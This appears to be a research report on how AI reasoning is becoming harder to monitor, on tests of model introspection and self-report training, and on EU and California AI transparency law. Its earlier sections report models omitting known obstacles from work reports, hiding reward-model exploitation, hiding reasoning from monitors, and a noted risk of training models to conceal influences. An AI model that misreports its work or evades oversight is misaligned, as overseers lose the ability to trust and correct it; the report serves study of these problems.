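This matters for any rule requiring companies to show their models' reasoning. An operator could use the system prompt to tell the model what to leave out of its reasoning, such as the name of a sponsor. Such an instruction would mostly have failed with the models of early 2026, but it might well work with Astra. If it did, the published reasoning would accurately record what the model wrote but would not reliably show what influenced it.

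OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the causes. It reports that models which predict text better can also do more without written reasoning, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. These are ordinary ways of making a model more capable, and the researchers expect chains to become harder to monitor as models improve. A year earlier, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability, but it had studied only two training runs and warned that larger ones might differ.

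One of the design changes is recurrent depth, in which a network passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before it produces the next token. The extra computation produces no text. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes the damage so far is minimal.

Monitorability showed no sign of recovering in the next release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) discusses its monitoring results under the heading "Astra is Hard to Monitor". Mowshowitz also relays a finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work afterwards. On 2 December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) said that the institute's pre-release tests also found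 several of the properties that make systems monitorable getting weaker.

Developers have some control over how easy a model's reasoning is to monitor. In 2025 OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes and found that a smaller model, given more room to reason, could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and that its reasoning was easier to monitor. The smaller model is slightly less capable and needs much more computing for each answer, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once and compared their abilities only on maths, science and coding, so the size of the tax for other kinds of question is unknown.

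## Introspection, and training models to report on themselves

As models write out less of their reasoning, users who want to know how an assistant reached its answer depend more on what the assistant reports when asked. Suppose the cat owner asks whether the sister's remark made a difference, and the assistant says it did. Anyone who read the conversation could have guessed this, because the question included the remark and assistants often go along with what users tell them. The reply is better evidence than that guess only if the assistant has information that a reader lacks.

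Tests of introspection look for information a model has about itself that an observer lacks, usually called privileged access. A model introspects if it reports an internal state by accessing that state, and an observer with the same inputs could not have inferred the report. Nisbett and Wilson used a similar criterion for people.

The owner may not care how the assistant knows, as long as its report is right. For example, a model could learn that it tends to follow suggestions on hard questions and apply that rule to itself, as an outsider would. Privileged access matters most when nobody can check the report, because a model without it can only make a guess that others could also make.

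### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues ran an early test of privileged access. They asked models to predict features of answers they had not yet given, such as whether the next number they wrote in a sequence would be odd or even, then checked the predictions against the models' actual answers. Without training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples from various tasks raised its accuracy on new tasks from 32.6% to 49.4%.

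Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour using the same facts. Llama's predictions were more accurate by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning, its predictions changed to match, although the researchers had given it no facts about the change.

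This is some evidence of privileged access, but the outsider was a different kind of model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that such an advantage could come from differences between the two models' training data or built-in tendencies. Llama might be better than GPT-4o at predicting any model that resembles Llama.

The result is also of limited use to the cat owner. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict whether its answer will be odd or even by working out the answer internally and then checking it. A model could do this without knowing why it would give that answer. The trained models also struggled to predict longer outputs, such as stories.

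### Reporting preferences learned in training

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report the reasons for their choices. They invented 100 shoppers with names from fiction, such as a Macbeth who was choosing a flat. Each shopper cared about five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight, w, between −100 and 100. If a is how much of an attribute an option has, the shopper picks the option with the higher total:

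score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then asked the models, in fresh conversations, how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights implied by the models' own choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

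Common sense couldn't have produced these reports, because a shopper was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers asked the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The test is stricter than Freedman and Toni's, in which a copy of the model could guess what mattered in choosing a drug.

After Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports of the weights for half the shoppers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The correlations also rose for preferences that nobody had deliberately trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

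Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. The training that gave a model a preference may also have given it a tendency to describe that preference correctly, without the model examining its own internal workings.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models and checked them during training. The table shows two correlations for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights.

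| Checkpoint | Between the target weights and the model's choices | Between the model's choices and its reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model already chose much as the invented shoppers would, but it described their preferences badly. At the later checkpoint, it described them accurately, although nobody had trained it to do so. A developer who tested only the choices would see little difference between the two versions.

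Accurate reporting did not always follow. Among the Qwen3 models of different sizes, only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. Those with four and eight billion weights ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to be the reverse of the truth. The larger of two Gemma 4 models came to report accurately without the late jump.

Atkinson and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the match between reports and choices, and "grounding" for whether a report comes from the process it describes. To look for grounding, they examined where the models stored the preferences. The accurate version of the large Qwen3 model relied on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate version did. When they restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. They suspect that the parts of a network that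 put facts into words can use a preference only if the network stores it early enough.

They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. In 32 pairs of models, the average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate models used some of the same mechanisms for both tasks. An auditor could look for this overlap without reading the reports, but would need the model's weights. The method has also been tried only on simple preferences like these.

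### Noticing an altered activation

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed models' internal states directly, as the causation condition requires. In one example, he recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. The difference represents the idea of capital letters. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked what it noticed, adding the difference to its activations while it processed the question.

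Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, and did so immediately, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the change. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected idea about 20% of the time. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

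The models missed about four out of five injections even under favourable conditions, and Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". The experiment also verified only part of each successful report. For example, Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", a detail it may have made up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it did not belong, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the idea of bread to the model's activations from before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on the text. The answer could also be wrong, since the model had not chosen the word in either case.

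How often a model reports an injection depends on its training and on the prompt. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when models answered as the assistant character that post-training creates. The paper cites other work in which a small amount of fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, and models correctly named 71.2% of ideas that were not in the training examples.

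A model's denial can be wrong even when its activations contain the relevant information. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had injected an idea, although its activations showed clear signs of detecting one. Those signs weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI works, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

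### Detecting an injection or just something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results do not establish introspection. They first criticize experiments in which researchers calculate a label from a model's activations and ask the model to predict it. An outsider can often infer the label from the text, so a correct prediction does not show that the model has access to its activations.

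In one such experiment, models read a claim that contradicted what they knew, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They then predicted a label for how strongly their activations favoured one of the two answers. For the true answer, Gemma 3 was right 48% of the time, while a simple classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues constructed labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, and the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the most common label.

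This objection doesn't apply to Lindsey's experiment, because an injection changes the activations but not the text. However, an injection also makes the model's state unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection, in which an odd prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had detected injections with few false alarms, much as Claude had, but they also reported an injection in many of these trials.

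Offering "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer did not help much. Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Both models seem to have detected something odd but could not identify its source. Claude might do better, but Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used because outsiders have no access to their activations.

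They also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states as such. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold could detect injections very reliably, but nobody would call that self-knowledge. A more practical problem for the cat owner is that a model that can only detect oddities would not notice the influence of a sister's opinion about a houseplant, because such an opinion is ordinary.

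Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show that one kind of injection is also very easy to detect. They gave a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model nine short sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. The model, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, was right 89.6% of the time, while guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time.

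The classifier was right 37.2% of the time even before pretraining, when the model's weights were random, so the network's design alone spreads traces of the change. A model that learns to report such an obvious trace may still have no access to the subtler causes of its answers. The model's own accuracy also depended on where the change was injected, falling from 89.6% at the first layer to 37.7% at the seventh. In both cases the injected change was four times as large as a typical activation, so the result is far from showing that a model can detect an influence as slight as a sister's remark.

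### Training a model to report what it relied on

A developer can train a model to give accurate reports without first settling whether it can introspect. *Did the Model Use That?* presents a method called CREDIT, which trains a model to end each answer with a line stating which supplied information it relied on. It uses counterfactual tests to find out what that line should have said:

1. Ask the model a question together with a piece of information that points to a certain answer. Record its reasoning, its answer and its closing line.
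2. Remove the information and ask the question four more times.
3. If the model first gave the answer that the information pointed to, and gave it at most once in the four reruns, label the information influential. If the model did not adopt that answer in the first place, or gave it at least three times without the information, label it non-influential. If it gave the answer in exactly two reruns, drop the example.
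4. Rewrite only the closing line. For influential information, the new line names it and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise, the line becomes "RELIED ON: none".
5. Fine-tune the model on the corrected examples.

Suppose a model answers "poisonous" when the question includes the sister's remark. If it gives that answer in only one of four attempts without the remark, the corrected line names the sister. If it gives that answer in all four, the corrected line is "none", even though the sister was right and the model agreed with her.

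The researchers first tested eleven frontier models without training them, only instructing them to write the closing line. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.66. Nine of them reported only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini reported 71%, but it also reported 65% of the suggestions that had no influence, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.53. GPT-5.5 reported 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66.

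The table compares several ways of improving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a test set of questions with users' suggestions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Where the acknowledgement appears | Influential suggestions left out | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Final answer | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Told to name only what changed its answer | Final answer | 96% | 3% | 0.51 |
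| Trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning | Reasoning | 20% | 32% | 0.74 |
| Same | Final answer | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Trained on closing lines from randomly chosen examples | Final answer | 78% | 22% | 0.50 |
| Trained with CREDIT | Final answer | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

A model trained to mention influences in its reasoning still left them out of its final answer, which is the part users see. Training on randomly chosen closing lines taught the model the format but not when to mention a suggestion, so the improvement came from the counterfactual labels.

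Four open models trained with CREDIT scored 0.85 to 0.90 on this test set. The frontier models were tested on a different, larger set, so comparing scores on that set is fairer. The three main trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81 on it, still clearly better than the frontier models despite being small.

Some of this success comes from easy cases, where the model repeats a wrong suggestion and the suggestion was probably the reason. The researchers therefore also scored the answers that agreed with the suggestion separately. On these, the three main models scored 0.74 to 0.82 in the small test set and 0.69 to 0.75 in the larger one. The owner's question is of this harder kind, since the assistant may agree with the sister either because of her remark or because it already knew.

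The closing lines can still mislead. After training, Qwen3-8B made a mistake in about one case in six across several kinds of information. The researchers found that in 32 of the 50 omissions they examined, the model had presented the influenced answer as its own knowledge. They also warn that a developer could use the same labels to train a model to conceal what influenced it.

CREDIT does not require introspection, and its creators do not claim that it produces any. A trained model might learn which questions it finds hard and infer that a suggestion probably changed its answer to those. The labels also count a suggestion as an influence only if it changed the answer, so if the sister's remark made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway, the correct closing line is "none".

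### What carries over to new cases

The researchers trained the models on four kinds of information: users' suggestions, retrieved passages, the output of software tools, and answers from another AI. They then tested Qwen3-8B on kinds it had not seen in training. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for tags attached to a question, and from 0.68 to 0.79 for suggestions from people who claimed to be experts. The gains were smaller when the researchers reworded these tests.

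The score for notes in the system prompt barely rose, from 0.62 to 0.63. An operator would use the system prompt to tell the model to favour a sponsor's product, and users would have particular reason to want such an instruction reported.

Training the model only on users' suggestions made its reports about tool outputs worse, lowering its score from 0.72 to 0.53. The model had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing. In a separate check, it wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a tool's output had determined the answer. A regulator who tested only users' suggestions would have missed this problem.

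Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, worked on whole explanations instead of a closing line. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, a question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the inserted word is "secretly". The explanation should mention the secrecy if the answer changes from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", but not if the answer stays the same. Training rewarded the model for explanations that met this standard.

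They measured the correlation between whether an insertion was influential and whether the model mentioned it, which is 1 for perfect reporting and 0 for guessing. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 on the kinds of question used in training, and reached 0.691 on new kinds. These figures are on a different scale from balanced accuracy. If half the insertions were influential and the model made both kinds of mistake equally often, a correlation of 0.664 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 0.83.

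The training carried over to new questions much better than to new kinds of insertion. After training only on randomly inserted words, Llama 3.1 8B improved somewhat on phrases expressing a user's opinion, but training only on those phrases did not improve its results on random words. Qwen3-8B did not improve in either direction. Cheah and colleagues cannot yet explain the difference.

They also found that a model can learn to recognise an influence without learning to disclose it. After ordinary fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions, models could predict fairly well which insertions had changed their answers, but still left those insertions out of their explanations. The models trained to acknowledge influence in their reasoning had a similar gap.

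In 2025, OpenAI researchers worked on another kind of report, a confession that a model gives after its answer as part of training for honesty. *Did the Model Use That?* distinguishes confessions from CREDIT, which trains the model to name its influences in the answer itself. A confession that names the sister needs the same counterfactual test as any other explanation given after the answer.

### Turning activations into words

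An activation verbaliser offers a way to get a description without relying on the original model to give one. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, called a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The researchers measure success by comparing the result with what they would get by guessing the average activation every time:

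variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations / error of always guessing the average)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The researchers first trained both models on short texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Without the first step, some descriptions became garbled even as the score improved, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not readability.

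The descriptions have helped researchers find the causes of odd behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had treated the user as a native Russian speaker from early in the conversation. The question mentioned vodka, but the descriptions began referring to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

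This made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data. They searched it and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. The model had apparently learned to look for clues to a user's "real" language. The descriptions gave the researchers an idea of what to look for but did not identify those examples. The researchers could check the idea because they had the training data.

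In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculator tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers separately traced the model's internal features and reached the same explanation. A user could easily have assumed that the number came from the tool.

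The descriptions also contained many false statements, and further training did not make these less common. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

These claims were about the text the model had read, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check them. Claims about what the model was doing with the text are harder to check. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could also add inferences that the original activation does not contain.

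The method would take a lot of compute to offer to every user. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, and every word of an answer has activations. The researchers consider it impractical to describe all the activations in a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can pass the training test even if it is wrong about what the activation does. The test requires only enough information to rebuild the activation, which a description can provide by identifying it.

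Suppose a verbaliser produces this description while the assistant is answering the cat owner: "Peace lilies, cats, a relative's opinion. The model is deferring to the relative." The first sentence might be enough to rebuild the activation. The score would then barely change if the second sentence were false and the model were ignoring the sister, even though the owner wants to know whether the model is deferring to her.

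Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the descriptions capture more than the topic. In one test, the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers led to a penalty, and converted the edit into a change in the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not specify which number to write.

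Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state affected the choice, but reply that the result does not show what kind of state it was. It could have been a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit might have had the same effect on each. The researchers also found that deleting true statements from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But that test was noisy and covered only statements about the text.

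Šekrst and Geld's argument about what the training rewards is philosophical, and they ran no experiments to measure how often the explanations are wrong. Anthropic itself advises treating the descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this works best for ordinary behaviour, where other tests exist. An auditor who wants to know whether a commercial model has a hidden goal may have no independent record to compare with the description.

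### Reports about training data

None of these experiments tested whether a model can report which training documents influenced an answer. The models in Plunkett and colleagues' study could describe the preferences they had learned, but nobody asked them which of the 5,000 example choices those preferences came from. CREDIT covers only information in the context. Huang and colleagues' models came closer, because they learned to name the document that contained a fact, but the researchers scored those citations for correctness, not for whether the document had changed the answer.

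One result from the natural language autoencoders looks like an exception. To test auditing methods, researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed biases in the models that score answers during training. The resulting model exploited those biases and hid this. Descriptions of its activations sometimes mentioned the Oxford study, even when the question was about hidden goals in general.

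However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built that verbaliser from a copy of the same model, so it had already learned the same things about the study and may have added the name from memory. Even if the name came from the activation, it would show that the model was representing the study, not that a particular document had changed its answer.

CREDIT's approach could in principle extend to training data, but the labels would be much harder to produce. Testing the effect of the sister's remark only requires asking the question four more times without it, whereas testing the effect of a web page would require pretraining the model again without that page, and would produce labels for that page alone. Nearly all pages that repeat a common fact would also get the label "non-influential".

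Researchers could afford a smaller experiment. They could fine-tune a model on several groups of documents, repeat the fine-tuning with a different group left out each time, and record which answers changed. They could then train the model fine-tuned on all the groups to name the groups whose removal had changed its answers, and test it on groups and questions left out of that training. To show privileged access, the model would have to do better than an outsider given only the documents, the question and the answer.

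## What existing law and standards require, and of whom

Lawmakers place duties on the people and companies that build or use a chatbot, because the chatbot can't pay a fine or appear in court and so can't itself be legally required to answer a question. The EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), places most of its duties on "providers" and "deployers". Providers develop an AI system or model and offer it under their own name. Deployers use a system in their work. A pet-care app that sells an assistant under its own brand is the provider of that assistant, even if another company trained the model inside it.

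A law can affect what a chatbot tells people by requiring the provider to build it to answer certain questions. Other laws require a company to publish a document or write to someone, and even an accurate reply from a chatbot can't satisfy those laws.

### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

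The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on Article 50 in July 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026), they allow any format that properly informs people, such as text or speech, but a sentence hidden in the terms and conditions is not enough. Providers must also design the system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or is likely to be confused about it. An operator that gives its assistant a human name and life story would therefore still have to let it say that it is an AI when asked.

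A chatbot's statement that it is an AI can satisfy this rule if it comes at the start of the conversation. Disclosing this only when asked would not comply, because some people would never ask.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act generally requires providers to ensure that people are told when they are interacting with an AI system. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring an AI system to answer a question about itself, and whether it is an AI is the question that models answer most reliably. The duty does not cover the system's maker or version, so a chatbot that names the wrong maker can still comply. Article 53 requires companies that train general-purpose models to give technical information to businesses that build on them, so the developer of a pet-care app can find out about the model it uses. Article 50 does not require the developer to pass this information on to the app's users.

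Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, such as a watermark. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems they had put on the market before 2 August, so the rule now applies to both old and new systems. The guidelines exempt very short outputs and computer code. Under the guidelines, providers should also make detection tools available to people likely to come across the content. Anthropic's text detector doesn't meet this expectation because ordinary users can't yet try it.

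According to Addleshaw Goddard, breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small and medium-sized businesses.

### Names and versions in California

The California AI Transparency Act requires more specific information about origin, but only for images, video and audio. SB 1000 amended the Act on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), each file must contain, as far as technically feasible, a hidden disclosure giving the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The disclosure must now also show whether the system created the content or altered it. SB 1000 removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the law applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that the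 public can use in California.

If the cat owner asked an assistant for a picture of a peace lily, the image file would have to name the exact model version. Most models in Yan and colleagues' test got that detail wrong or left it out. A written answer about the plant would not need any such disclosure.

Providers must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure when someone uploads a file or gives its web address. The tool depends on information the provider put in the file, so if the provider labelled the file with the wrong version, the tool would show users the wrong version too. A file without a disclosure might be a photograph or come from another company's system.

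If a provider licenses its system to another business and knows that the business has modified it so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it and report back. If the licensee does not, the provider must report it to California's attorney general. Providers don't have to look for violations.

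### Public summaries of training data

The EU and California both require developers to publish a general description of the data they used to train a model, but neither requires anyone to identify the data that shaped a particular answer.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Most developers of open-source models don't have to give regulators and business customers the technical documentation that other developers must supply, but they do have to publish the summary.

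The Commission published a template for these summaries in July 2025. Developers use it to report the approximate amount of each type of data, name large public datasets, and describe licensed, crawled, user-supplied and AI-generated data. They also explain how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. For crawled websites, they must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content collected, although smaller companies can list fewer. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives only general categories instead of domain names.

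From a full list, a veterinary publisher could learn that the developer had collected pages from its site, but not whether a particular page was still in the data after filtering or had influenced any answer. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check whether a developer has completed the summary. But under the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the office should not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

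California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the twelve topics that a developer must cover on its website:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose.
3. How many data points they contain, for which ranges and estimates are allowed.
4. What kinds of data they contain.
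5. Whether they include material protected by intellectual property rights, or are entirely in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate information about consumers.
9. Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them.
10. When the developer collected the data, and whether collection is continuing.
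11. When the developer first used the data.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data.

AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. It also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model, as Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) points out, so the company behind the pet-care app might have to publish its own summary. The law sets no penalties, but the state could probably enforce it under its Unfair Competition Law.

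Developers have so far answered in very general terms. OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, both list broad groups of data, such as public internet material and user data. OpenAI adds that it began collecting data around 2018. An illustrator could learn from such a summary where and when a developer collected images, but not whether the developer used a particular drawing.

Orr compares these disclosures to what the legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls "transparency theater", in which companies comply for show. He points out that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to reveal as little as possible. He also doubts that more detailed summaries would solve the problem. He argues that developers put datasets together through improvised decisions, then write documentation that makes the process look orderly and hides the points at which someone could have objected.

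Orr's description of companies resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found when they asked people for their reasons. But companies leave records, such as emails and code, which an auditor could compare with the published account. AB 2013 doesn't require such an audit. Two other laws that California passed in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a system of independent AI auditing, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Auditors could in principle examine claims about training data if a developer hired them to or another law required it.

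Lawsuits currently provide some of the closest scrutiny of training data disclosures. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports on a copyright case in which Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data for its AI. The judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". Users who read a published summary of training data have no comparable way to question it.

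### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California in December 2025 to stop it from enforcing AB 2013. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that making a company reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation.

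The argument about speech depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, American courts are more lenient when a law requires businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. According to LawAI, xAI wants to limit that decision to preventing deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. In its appeal, xAI argued that California had asserted only an interest in "consumer curiosity", and that this was not enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026).

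California replies that the summaries contain facts that help people choose between AI systems. "That is classic commercial speech," the state's attorney general wrote in a filing quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argues that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from. LawAI notes that this argument is weakened because the law does not require developers to report on bias or what they did to reduce it.

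On trade secrets, xAI described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California's lawyers reply that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not named a specific secret it would have to publish.

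In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about how companies develop AI. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

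Both sides' arguments depend on how much detail a "high-level summary" must contain. If the summaries published so far are detailed enough to comply, rivals and consumers can learn little from them. If California demanded a list of websites and licensed collections, consumers could compare systems more easily, but xAI's trade-secret claim would be stronger.

The case could affect many other disclosure rules. LawAI warns that xAI's arguments would cast doubt on parts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, as well as common disclosure requirements outside AI. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts have similar worries. The Knight Institute argues in a brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that large technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems and that laws like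 AB 2013 can weaken this control.

### Explaining a decision about a person

The law gives people much stronger rights to an explanation when a company uses a computer to make an important decision about them, such as when a bank's software refuses their loan application.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can ask for human involvement, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article would help someone find out why an assistant called a plant poisonous, because that answer is not a decision about them.

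In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, after Dun & Bradstreet used an automated system to assess CK's creditworthiness. CK asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute over the answer reached the court.

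The court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

That is a form of counterfactual test. If the bank requires 600 points for a loan and the owner scored 570, the bank can change one detail at a time and run the software again:

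| Change to the application | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | Refused |
| Income €200 a month higher | 585 | Refused |
| Last year's missed payment removed | 620 | Approved |

The bank can truthfully tell the owner that the application would have been approved without the missed payment, and that €200 more income would not have helped. It can find this out through tests, without the software describing itself, but it has to choose the tests carefully. If the owner had missed two payments and either was enough for a refusal, the bank would have to remove both together, as with the two pages about peace lilies.

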